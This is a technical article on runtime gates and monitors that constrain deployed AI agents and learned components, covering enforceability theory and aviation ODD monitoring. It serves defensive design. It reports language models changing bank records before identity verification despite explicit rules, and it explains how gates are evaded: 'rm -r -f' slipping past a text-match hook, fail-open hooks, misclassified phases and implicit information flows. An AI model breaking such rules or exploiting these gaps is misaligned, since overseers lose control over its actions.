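# Runtime precondition gates for deployed AI components and how far they can be relied on

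## Preconditions, gates and learned components

A runtime precondition gate is a check that lets software start, continue or act only while stated conditions hold. The conditions concern the surroundings or the request, such as whether the software is running on an approved machine, a vehicle is inside a permitted area, a camera has enough light, or a customer has proved who they are. Engineers have long built such checks into ordinary programs and machinery, and they now also build them around learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training and which nobody can predict by reading the parameters. Examples include a language model that issues commands to a bank's database and a trained policy that steers a robot. If the check is sound, it should keep the component within bounds whatever the component computes, so it would matter much less that nobody can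 read the component. How far a gate can be relied on to do this depends on several separate assumptions, which are easier to see after looking at what programmers mean by a precondition.

### Contracts between caller and routine

Newton's method can be used to write a function that computes the square root of a number x. The function starts from a positive guess g, replaces g with the average of g and x/g, and repeats until g² is close enough to x. It works only if x is not negative. This is its precondition, a statement that must be true before the function runs. Its postcondition is a statement that must be true when it finishes, here that |g² − x| is below some small tolerance. An invariant is a statement that stays true throughout, here that g > 0. If x is −1 and the starting guess is 1, the first round gives g = 0 and the next divides by zero. If x is −4, g moves between positive and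 negative values and the loop runs forever without raising an error, because g² is never negative and so never gets close to −4. Stating the precondition in the manual does not prevent someone from calling the function with either value.

In design by contract, a theory developed by Bertrand Meyer, the designer of the programming language Eiffel, the caller is responsible for a routine's precondition and the routine for its postcondition. A false precondition therefore reveals a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition reveals a bug in the routine. Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, compares calling a routine to hiring a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours but has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy. Contrary to what many programmers learn, Meyer concludes that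 a routine should not test its own precondition. Either the contract includes the condition or the routine's body handles the case where it is false, but not both, because redundant checks add code and more code brings more faults. The caller must guarantee the condition but doesn't have to test it if, for example, the preceding step always makes it true.

Eiffel can evaluate these statements, called assertions, while a program runs. Meyer uses this mainly for debugging. The developer chooses how much to check in each module, from nothing to every assertion. Eiffel checks only preconditions by default, and with checking off, assertions have no effect on execution. Similarly, Python drops its assert statements when the user starts it with the optimisation flag, and Java ignores them unless the user enables them at launch. Switching assertions off is reasonable when developers believe they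 have removed the bugs, but an assertion switched off before release no longer constrains the program. It only documents, often very well, what the developers took to be true.

### What makes a check a gate

A gate is a mechanism outside or around a component that tests a precondition while the system is in use, then permits, refuses or limits what follows. It reverses Meyer's division of labour because its designers do not want to rely on the caller's guarantee. The component's actions and outputs are then only proposals, which take effect if the gate permits them. Security engineers have an older name for this kind of device, the reference monitor, which *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes as a small, tamperproof component that mediates every access to a protected resource.

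An instruction to a component is not a gate, although people often use it as one. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic tells users that the agent treats this file as "context, not enforced configuration", and that anyone who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides should use a hook, a small program that runs before the action does. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested language models on customer service for a simulated bank, under the rule that no record may change before the customer's identity has been verified. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 41.7% of tasks, and in 15.6% when it had written files that spelled out the procedure. Asking a model to reconsider its own plan has the same limitation.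 *Think Before You Act* (2026) observes that self-revision does not by itself check whether a consequential action satisfies a policy before the action runs.

A monitor that only reports is not a gate either. Besanson complains that organisations often check the obligations meant to constrain an AI agent only after it has acted. The SARC design therefore separates a gate, which runs before the action, from an auditor, which runs after it. The auditor can change the rules for later actions, but it cannot stop one already taken, such as a payment.

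The boundary between a gate and a content filter is less clear. A filter judges text, such as whether a message looks dangerous, whereas a precondition concerns the state of the world or of the request. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the agent has a login with permission to write to a code repository. An attacker cannot pass this check by rewording the request, because the result depends on the login record. Some real gates mix the two approaches. A sample script in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* blocks destructive commands by searching the command for "rm -rf". The script is placed where a gate should be, but it relies on a text match, so the equivalent command "rm -r -f" would get past it.

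Every gate has a condition, a measurement that establishes whether the condition holds, and a means of stopping what follows. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes similar parts in the rule language AgentSpec, which has a trigger that starts the check, a predicate and an enforcement mechanism. AgentSpec's designers have applied it to program execution, robots and automated driving. The parts of a gate can be complex, and a gate around a learned component may itself contain one. The gate in *Think Before You Act*, for example, combines exact checks of recorded facts with a trained decision model whose answer counts only above a set probability.

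Lim and colleagues show that a gate with the right condition can fail if it is enforced in the wrong place. One of their agents ran inside a program that tracked the phase of the conversation and sent the model back to verification if it reached the execution phase too early. But the program inferred the phase from rules of thumb, and the model could change a record while the program classified it as only giving advice. Unverified changes occurred in 4.4% of tasks, against 4.3% without the program, and the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 46% to 20%. The researchers then attached the same condition to the database commands themselves, so that any change requested before verification returned a request to verify. None of the 467 changes went through early, and the success rate was 49%. The absence of early changes was nearly guaranteed, because the new rule intercepts exactly the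 event the researchers were counting. They also tested it on only one model in one simulated bank. The first version's failure is more instructive, because its condition was worded identically.

Gates also differ in when they check. A gate at start-up decides whether the software may run at all, which suits conditions that rarely change, such as the identity of the machine. A gate before each action suits conditions specific to each request. Continuous checking suits conditions that can lapse during an action, such as daylight or position. The timing matters because a condition can change between the check and the action that relies on it. Meyer noted this problem in programs that run in parallel. A caller finds that a queue has room, but another caller fills it, so the first caller's insertion fails despite the check. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives a commercial example. An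 agent that may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 on its own approves a claim for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The earlier approval is no longer valid, so the paper places its check before each action and repeats it after any relevant change.

### Two ways to fail and two ways to be wrong

A gate is software or hardware and can break. When it cannot reach a verdict, a gate either refuses the action (fail-closed) or permits it (fail-open). *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) describes a fail-closed design in which all of an agent's commands pass through a network gateway, so the commands fail when the gateway is down. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) extends the principle to missing evidence, saying that the gate must refuse if a decision depends on something the gate cannot verify.

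Claude Code's hooks fail open by default. According to Anthropic, a hook blocks an action if it ends with exit code 2 or returns an explicit denial. If it crashes with another code and gives no valid answer, or never starts because someone mistyped its file path, the user sees a notice and the action goes ahead. Administrators can set an option that makes a hook's failure block the action instead. The default is right for a hook that tidies up formatting, but when a hook enforces a safety rule, a mistyped path can leave the rule unenforced, and the documentation warns about this case.

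A gate in perfect working order can still give the wrong answer, in either of two directions. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines the corresponding rates for a gate that accepts or rejects finished work, and the same definitions serve for actions:

- the false admission rate, *a* = P(gate permits | it should refuse)
- the false block rate, *b* = P(gate refuses | it should permit)

Neither rate means much alone, because a gate can reach *a* = 0 by refusing everything or *b* = 0 by permitting everything. The first gate is useless, and the second is worse because it also issues certificates. The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose 10,000 proposals reach a gate that should refuse 100 of them, and both rates are 5%. The gate lets 5 bad proposals through and blocks 495 good ones. About five in six of its refusals are mistakes, which gives whoever runs the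 system a daily reason to switch it off. Outages also count towards these rates. A gate that fails open adds to *a* whenever it is down, and one that fails closed adds to *b*.

### What changes when the component is learned

Design by contract assumes that someone can establish what the caller will do. For example, a programmer can read the calling code, show that an argument is never negative, and leave out the test for it. This is not possible when the caller is a learned component, because it has no written specification to reason from. A violated precondition also does not reveal a faulty line to correct, so the most anyone can do is retrain the component and measure again.

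Measurements are a weak substitute for a specification because they can depend on the test. Lim and colleagues kept the model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and the rule the same but changed the program that simulated the bank's customer. The model altered records before verification in 32.0% of tasks with one simulated customer and in 10.4% with a stronger one. The designer of a gate therefore has to assume that the component might propose anything.

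How much a gate must withstand depends on the source of the failure. Chance faults, such as a sensor misreading or a late message, are the mildest. The component itself is harder to guard against because, even without anything resembling intent, it may try again after each refusal or reach the same result through a command that the gate does not cover. The person who runs the machine may also find the gate inconvenient or want exactly what it forbids. In Claude Code, users can turn off their own hooks with one line in a settings file. That line does not affect hooks that an administrator has set for the whole organisation, though the administrator can remove those as well. Anyone who claims that a gate is reliable therefore has to specify which sources of failure they mean, since a gate that handles noisy sensors very well may give no protection against its owner.

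### The separation argument

The case for gating learned components rests on one argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) discusses control systems in which an unverified learned component, the "generator", sends proposals to a gate. The paper states the argument's central idea: "the safety case should attach to the gate, not to the generator". Developers could then retrain or replace the component without repeating the safety work, which is very useful when new versions appear faster than anyone can certify a whole system. Written out in full, this separation argument needs six premises.

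1. **The constraint is of a kind a gate can enforce.** There is a definite moment at which stopping the component prevents the breach.
2. **The condition captures the requirement.** Whenever the tested condition holds, the thing that people actually wanted holds as well. For vehicles and robots the condition usually comes from an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions for which engineers designed the system.
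3. **The gate can tell whether the condition holds.** Its false admission rate *a* is low enough for the purpose, at a false block rate *b* that leaves the system useful.
4. **Everything passes through the gate, and its verdict stands however the component chooses or repeats proposals.** The first half of this is the no-bypass condition: the component has no other way to affect the world.
5. **What follows a refusal is safe.** The system stops, continues with less authority, or passes control to a simpler controller or a person, and none of these does harm of its own.
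6. **Nobody can remove or deceive the gate.** This includes the owner of the machine. When the machine stands on someone else's premises, a distant party may have to rely on remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the machine has loaded.

These assumptions imply that the constraint holds whatever the component does. Suppose the component proposes something that would breach the requirement. The proposal reaches the gate because there is no other route, and nobody has tampered with the gate. The condition captures the requirement, so it is false for this proposal, and the gate detects that. The gate refuses the proposal in time to prevent the breach, and what the system does next is safe. This reasoning doesn't depend on why the component made the proposal or how it works inside, so the component can be opaque.

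Real gates satisfy the third premise only up to some error, so the conclusion also holds only with some probability. Wan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of a violation that stays the same even if someone swaps the component in the middle of a run. The guarantee does not cover usefulness, because in their analysis the component still determines how often the system abstains and how often it completes its task. A sound gate would refuse most of what a bad enough component proposed.

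## Which constraints a gate can enforce

The first premise of the separation argument is that a gate can enforce the constraint. This requires a definite moment at which stopping the component prevents the breach. For example, if software may run only on approved machines, a gate can prevent a breach by refusing to start it on any other machine. A rule that the software must finish its work has no such moment, because stopping the software cannot make it finish. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which constraints a gate can enforce, and the answer depends largely on whether the gate can do anything besides refuse.

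### Schneider's theorem

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. He describes a run of the program as a sequence of actions, which is finite if the program stops and infinite if it never does. The monitor has the actions taken so far and the one the program is about to take. It has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done with different inputs. A rule must therefore meet three conditions if such a monitor is to enforce it:

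1. The rule judges each run by itself, because the monitor has only one run to go by.
2. If the rule rejects an unfinished run, it also rejects every continuation of that run. The program might stop at any step, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later actions will make up for it.
3. If the rule rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps. Otherwise the monitor would never reach the point of acting.

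A rule that meets all three is a safety property. In symbols, let P be the set of runs that the rule allows and σ[..i] the first i actions of a run σ. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce a rule that is not a safety property. A rule is a safety property if every breach happens at a definite step and nothing that follows can repair the breach.

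He also shows how to build the monitor, by running a small automaton alongside the program. His own example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The rule that nothing is sent after access is revoked has the same form and needs two states:

```
     any action              any action
    except revoke            except send
       +---+                    +---+
       |   v                    |   v
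 --->  OPEN  ----- revoke ---> REVOKED
```

For each action the program proposes, the monitor looks for a matching arrow out of the current state and terminates the program if there is none. In the run *send, read, revoke, read, send*, the first two actions leave the automaton in OPEN, *revoke* moves it to REVOKED, and the second *read* keeps it there. The last *send* has no matching arrow, so the monitor stops the program before the message goes out. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however long the run. Schneider adds that a monitor that can also refuse a step and let the program try another can enforce exactly the same rules, so the theorem also covers gates that refuse actions without shutting the component down.

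Several monitors can run side by side, each enforcing its own safety property, and together they enforce all of them. A monitor can also enforce a rule indirectly, through a stricter safety property that implies it, but it will then refuse some harmless runs too. A monitor enforcing the strictest property of all would refuse every run.

### Obligations

Suppose a driving system must eventually hand control back once the driver asks for it. However long the driver waits, the system has not yet broken the rule, because it could still hand control back. Rules like this are called liveness properties, meaning that every unfinished run has some continuation that satisfies them. The monitor therefore never reaches a step at which it can detect a violation, and terminating the component would not help, since a stopped component cannot hand control back.

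A gate can block every action except the required one, but it cannot make the component take that action. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose only permitted action, once a customer has paid, is to deliver the service. An automaton can block every other action, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, once the driver has asked for a handover, a gate could refuse everything else. This would stop the component from doing other things, but the handover might still never happen.

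*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that must handle both kinds of rule. If an event obliges the agent to call a certain tool as its next action, the monitor rejects any other action, so the rule is a safety property. If the agent only has to respond eventually, the obligation stays open until it does, and the design needs an extra check at the end of the session. A gate that controls the end of the session could keep the session open until the agent responds, though the agent might never do so.

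Designers can often avoid the problem by requiring that something happen before a specific action, rather than eventually. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's skills, has rules that require the agent to meet an obligation, such as a review, before it releases a document. The gate can hold the document until the review has taken place, even though nobody can force the agent to do one.

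Another approach is to check the obligation before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) expresses rules such as "every execution eventually reaches this call" in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, and verifies them statically. This analysis provides information about all possible executions, which Schneider's monitors lack. But it needs something to analyse, such as a written plan or program, which a learned component's parameters do not provide.

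### Rules that compare runs

A gate cannot enforce rules about information flow, for a different reason. Suppose a hospital's assistant has access to each patient's diagnosis and must not reveal it to the receptionist. The receptionist asks which day to book, and the assistant answers "Tuesday". This answer is harmless by itself, but if the assistant names Tuesday for every patient with cancer and Thursday for everyone else, it reveals the diagnosis. Identifying the breach requires comparing this run with other runs, some of which never took place. Rules that relate several runs are called hyperproperties, and they fail the condition that each run can be judged by itself.

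Schneider's argument implies that a gate can cause an information leak by refusing runs, although refusing more runs can never break a safety property. If a program could produce every possible run, its answers would reveal nothing about the diagnosis, because every diagnosis would occur with every answer. If a gate removes some of those runs, the remaining answers may correlate with the diagnosis.

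Monitors said to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter safety property, such as a ban on sending anything after reading a secret file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. In its basic design, each response inherits the security labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received, whether or not they influenced the response. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative. But according to *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), the agent planner Fides, which tracks labels this way, does not stop implicit flows, where a secret affects which action the agent takes next rather than what the action contains. For example, an agent could reveal a diagnosis by whether it sends a routine reminder.

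Stronger enforcers exist, but they need more than one run. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) reports a prototype that enforces an information-flow rule on black-box systems, provided the enforcer receives several runs in parallel. For a deployed component, this would mean running several copies side by side. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) proves that, for several versions of the rule, no efficient mechanism can secure a black-box program without changing the behavior of programs that are already secure. The proofs concern programs that receive all their input at the start, but according to the paper, there is no reason to expect interactive programs to be easier.

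### Monitors that withhold actions

Schneider's monitor must accept or reject each action immediately. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, extend it to an edit automaton, which can also suppress an action while the program continues and insert actions of its own. Its main technique is to withhold actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then release them all once they form a sequence that the rule allows. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

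Edit automata can enforce some liveness properties. One example is the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton withholds every action until the audit appears, then releases the whole sequence. If the audit never comes, it releases nothing, which the rule also allows. Ligatti and his co-authors call a rule a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. Edit automata can enforce any renewal property that allows the empty run, provided a computer can decide whether a finite run is valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

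A run can satisfy some constraints without ever reaching a point where all its obligations are met. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It could open file 2 before closing file 1, open file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. This run is valid because every file is eventually closed, but after the start at least one file is always open. A monitor that withholds the program's actions until all files are closed would withhold this valid run forever.

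The more practical limit is that many actions cannot be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email, because there can be no reply until the email is sent. Some actions also have a different effect if they happen later, and a monitor may be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key.

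*Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for language-model agents, uses withholding where possible. When an agent changes a file, the monitor can apply the change to a copy that only the agent sees and decide later whether to apply it to the real file. According to the paper, a monitor that can only release or refuse an action must often guess whether the user authorised it, so it either refuses legitimate work or releases attacks. Postponing the decision allows more evidence to accumulate. If the monitor eventually refuses the change, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the change had taken place.

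### Events that a gate can only observe

Schneider's theorem shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. His counterexample is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because the breach occurs at a definite moment, when the time runs out, but the monitor cannot prevent the breach because it cannot stop time. If the limit counts the program's execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce the rule, because terminating the program stops the count.

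Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this into a general distinction between controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, and actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can refuse a login that comes too early. The rule is enforceable.
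- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks, the rule still holds. If the next event is another tick rather than a delivery, the system has broken the rule, and the monitor could not have prevented the tick. The rule is not enforceable.

Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor which can only terminate the system enforces a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every breach must become irreparable at an action the monitor can prevent. A computer must be able to decide whether a finite history is the beginning of a permitted run. The rule must also permit the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet. The revocation rule meets these conditions even though the gate cannot control when the user revokes access, because the breach happens at the later *send*, which the gate can prevent.

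To keep a moving machine inside a permitted area, a gate has to act before the machine reaches the boundary. A drone flying at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so its momentum will carry it out of the area if the gate first intervenes at the boundary. The gate therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, refusing any proposed action that would leave the drone less than its stopping distance from the boundary and applying the brakes itself.

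A gate can also enforce a duty with a deadline if it can perform the duty itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which formalises rules from the European data protection law, marks each event as observable, suppressable or causable. An enforcer that has a clock and can cause an action does not have to wait for the system to act. In the driving example, a gate that can switch the controls over could do so ten seconds after the driver's request without relying on the component, though the driver might not be ready to take over.

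In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) classify these models by whether the monitor can block each action and whether it can insert it. Schneider's monitor can block every action but insert none. An edit automaton can block and insert every action, and Basin's monitor can block some actions and only observe the rest. In real systems, a monitor's powers vary by action. For example, it can usually block an email but not write one on the program's behalf, and it can add a delay but not remove one. The scheme suggests that a gate's designer could start by listing the actions that matter and establishing whether the gate can block or insert each one.

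### Actions that nobody can take back

Agents that move money or send messages often act irreversibly, so their gates must decide before each action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, preprint, July 2026) works out what such a gate can do. The gate receives a proposed action and the history of actions that have already taken effect, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray requires the gate to be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule it enforces, whatever the component proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that if the component's proposals comply with the rule, the gate leaves them unchanged at every step.

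By his Theorem 1, a gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the permitted histories. The "if" direction is simple. The gate tracks the history, as in the two-state automaton above, and blocks any action that would turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. A compliant component never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

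For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite run whose every finite beginning also begins a permitted run. If the component proposes this forbidden run one action at a time, the gate has exactly the information at each step that it would have during a permitted run, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden run and is not sound. Ray shows that neither random decisions nor substitute actions prevent this failure. The argument applies to every possible sequence of proposals, which the separation argument needs because it makes no assumptions about the component.

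Ray illustrates the theory with an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user, under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a cap in a single day.
- It sends nothing after the user revokes access.

All three are safety properties. The revocation rule needs the two-state automaton. The cap needs a running total for each recipient and day, plus a trusted clock. If the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent someone $300, the gate blocks a further $250 but allows $200. Without a running total, the gate could not recognise which histories are permitted, so it could not enforce the cap. Rule languages differ in how well they support this kind of tracking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its language has no built-in notion of time,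 so anyone writing a rate limit has to track timestamps by hand.

A further rule might require that every payment is eventually confirmed. An edit automaton can enforce this by withholding each payment until its confirmation appears and then releasing both. Ray's gate cannot, because it has to allow or block the payment when the assistant proposes it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can retrieve the money. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that was about to confirm. Like Ray, Ligatti and colleagues require soundness and transparency, but their monitor may deliver a compliant run late, while Ray's must pass each compliant action when it is proposed.

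Withholding a payment until it is confirmed doesn't work if the confirmation is a receipt that the shop issues only after the money arrives, because the shop will never issue the receipt. If each payment needs its own confirmation, an assistant that always makes the next payment before confirming the last one creates the same difficulty as the program with overlapping files.

Ray proves that a gate cannot enforce the rule transparently, meaning without ever hindering compliant behaviour. A gate that blocked all payments would satisfy the rule, because there would be no payment left to confirm. An operator who accepts some hindrance can use a substitute rule, for example that the assistant may make no further payment while an earlier one lacks confirmation, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. This works only if the gate can refuse whatever creates the duty, so it does not help with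 the driver's request for control, which no gate should refuse.

All of these results assume a perfect test of the condition. Schneider's automaton always classifies an action correctly, Ligatti and Basin assume that a computer can decide whether a finite run is acceptable, and Ray states that his theorem relies on an infallible source of answers. The assumption is reasonable for the cap and the revocation rule, but not for the rule about personal data, because only a fallible judge can say whether an email contains any. The impossibility proofs still apply to real gates, because a gate that cannot enforce a rule with a perfect test cannot enforce it with a worse one. The guarantees need at least an allowance for errors before they apply to real gates.

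### Sorting deployment constraints

The table applies these results to constraints that people commonly want to place on a deployed component. It assumes that the gate's test is accurate and that every action passes through the gate.

| Constraint | Enforceable? | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only on approved machines | Yes | Refuses to start elsewhere |
| Changes a record only after an identity check | Yes | Refuses the change until the check has succeeded |
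| Stays below a daily spending cap | Yes | Keeps a running total |
| Sends nothing after revocation | Yes | Remembers the revocation and refuses to send |
| Stays inside a permitted area while moving | In another form | Keeps the stopping distance free and brakes |
| Eventually returns control to a person | In another form | Switches control over itself at a deadline |
| Eventually has its work reviewed | In another form | Holds the work until the review has taken place |
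| Eventually confirms every payment | In another form | Refuses the next payment until the last has a confirmation |
| Reveals nothing about a secret | In another form | Refuses all outside messages after the component reads the secret |
| Answers every request within three seconds | No, unless the gate can answer | Can only record the missed deadline |
| Finishes its task | No | Can only refuse actions, which may prevent completion |
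| Would decide the same way if the applicant's sex were different | No | Has no access to the run that did not happen |

For the constraints in the middle group, the gate enforces a substitute rule that may be stricter or weaker than the original. Keeping the stopping distance free, or refusing all messages after the component has read a secret, is stricter. It guarantees the original rule but also blocks some harmless actions. Forbidding a second unconfirmed payment is weaker than requiring every payment to be confirmed, because the last payment may remain unconfirmed. A deadline for returning control is stricter than "eventually", and it holds only if the gate can take control away. Anyone who relies on such a gate should therefore state the rule it actually enforces, since a customer who is told that the assistant confirms its payments will expect the last one to be confirmed too.

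## Turning a deployment requirement into a checkable condition

The second premise of the separation argument is that the condition captures the requirement, but requirements rarely come in a form that a machine can test. The operator of an air taxi may want to use a person detector only where it works reliably, but no instrument on board measures reliability. They measure height, speed, position and time, and a computer can look up which software version it is running. Someone has to choose limits on these values that mark out the situations in which the detector works reliably.

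If C is the condition and R the requirement, the premise is that C implies R in every situation the system meets. When this is false, better sensors don't help, because even a gate with perfect sensors will permit every case in which C is true and R is false, and its log will record each decision as correct. If C is false in some situations where R holds, the gate only blocks harmless work. Designers can therefore choose cautious limits, but they can't tell how cautious to be without knowing where R starts to fail.

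### Writing down the assumptions

In 1995 the software researchers Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed requirements monitoring, which means adding code to a running system to gather evidence on whether it still meets its requirements. They had in mind long-lived business software, whose environment changes after delivery. One purpose was to alert designers and users when a system was running in an environment it was not designed for. A gate applies the same kind of test before an action instead of reporting afterwards. For both monitors and gates, someone must first write down what the design assumes about its environment.

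For automated vehicles, this written record is the operational design domain (ODD), a term aviation borrowed from the car industry. In 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined the ODD of a learned component as the operating conditions under which it is specifically designed to work as intended, including limits on the environment, place and time of day. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) quotes this guidance at length. The ODD gives a range and a distribution for each parameter and accounts for dependencies between parameters, because the safe range of one may depend on the value of another.

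EASA uses a separate term, operational domain (OD), for the conditions under which the whole system should work. The component's domain is often narrower. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) gives the example of a take-off function that has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data from take-offs below sea level to train a model on them, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and another part of the system must handle the lower take-offs.

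Engineers can write down some conditions that a machine can't test. Torens, Gupta and colleagues point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* that a designer can easily list "cobblestone" as a road type, but it may be hard to distinguish from concrete with a sensor. Other terms can be defined by measurements. They cite a specification language that defines light rain as having both droplet size and rainfall rate below set values. Their own software automatically generates a monitor's rules from a table of such limits, which removes one source of mistakes but doesn't check whether the limits are right.

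### A person detector above a landing site

The German Aerospace Center tried out this approach with a drone standing in for an air taxi. A neural network looks for people in pictures from a downward-facing camera, and the aircraft should not start its landing if anyone is on the landing site. Torens, Jünger and their co-authors set one group of limits for the aircraft and a tighter group for the detector:

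| Quantity | Aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | within 45° | within 10° |
| Place | one airfield | four overlapping areas of the airfield |

The aircraft's domain also includes daylight and good weather, for which the researchers gave no numbers. Instead, a second monitor computes four properties of each picture. Brightness is the average grey value, and saturation is the average strength of the colours. Entropy stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, then

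H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

which is low when most pixels have similar values. The edge measure is the share of pixels at which the brightness changes sharply. The monitor applies fixed limits to these properties and also compares them statistically with the training pictures.

The researchers chose the limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Height matters because a person seen from 50 m covers about a sixth as many pixels as from 20 m. They set the speed range to the one they normally fly their drones in, and first tests at those speeds gave clear pictures. The 10-degree limit was an initial estimate of how far the drone would tilt while accelerating and braking. None of these limits came from an experiment that found the point where the detector stops working.

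In October 2022 the team flew twelve flights, all but the first with mannequins on the ground, and recorded 6,993 pictures. They labelled 587 of them by hand and compared the detector's output with the labels. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that the detector found:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Pictures taken within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

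The limits clearly separate better pictures from worse ones. But even within them the detector missed 13% of the mannequins, and a missed person is the dangerous error here. The drone can hover and look again, at up to 15 pictures a second, which helps if the misses are independent but much less if a person's clothing blends into the concrete in every picture.

The flights also show little about whether the limits are in the right place. The planned heights were 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 80 m, the planned speeds were 5 and 15 m/s, and the camera pointed either straight down or 45 degrees forward or backward. No flights were planned near any of the limits (50 m, 10 m/s and 10 degrees). The comparison therefore supports a height limit somewhere between 40 and 80 m, and would support 70 m about as well as 50 m.

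The position monitor worked as intended. It tracked the drone through the four areas in the right order, and a timer detected that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to the last. When a limit was broken, the software marked detections as untrustworthy and displayed the result to an operator on the ground. It had no connection to the autopilot, so it reported problems but did not yet act as a gate. The researchers calculated the improvement in precision and recall afterwards from the recordings.

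Connecting it would raise a question about the lower limit, because a landing aircraft has to pass through the last 20 metres, where the detector is outside its ODD and its output no longer counts. A gate could permit the descent based on an earlier image that showed nobody on the landing site, but someone might walk onto it after that. The requirement is that nobody is there at touchdown, but the condition covers only what the camera recorded from higher up.

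The limits also apply to only one detector. They describe where its training data came from, so a detector trained on other pictures would need new limits. This weakens the separation argument for requirements of the form "use only where it works". A spending cap is the same whichever model proposes the payments, so developers can replace the model without changing the gate. But when the condition describes where the component works, replacing the component can make the condition wrong even though the gate hasn't changed.

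### Conditions in a regulation

Lawmakers face the same translation problem. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed for long periods without input from the driver. The driver has to switch the system on deliberately, and it may become active only if all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and is available to take over.
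- The system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects safe operation.
- The recorder that stores who was driving is working.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
- The environmental and infrastructural conditions allow the operation.

If one of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally ask the driver at once to take over. The original version also limited the speed to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since 2023 permits up to 130 km/h.

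A belt sensor can test whether the belt is fastened, and a map can show which roads have a barrier. The last condition, however, restates the requirement. How much rain or lane-marking wear will still "allow the operation" depends on the car, so the manufacturer has to work out measurable limits and defend them to the approval authority. UN working parties have since drafted rules for automated driving in general, which rely more on the manufacturer's own description of the ODD and its case that the vehicle is safe within it. This makes sense because the systems differ so much, but it means that the regulation cannot establish whether the condition captures the requirement.

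### Facts that a command presupposes

In software, some conditions are much easier to find because a command itself implies them. For example, a command that runs the file `reproduce.py` presupposes that the file exists. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for coding agents that extracts such presuppositions from each proposed command and, before the command runs, reports every one that is false in the current state of the project. Unlike with an ODD, engineers don't have to write these conditions in advance.

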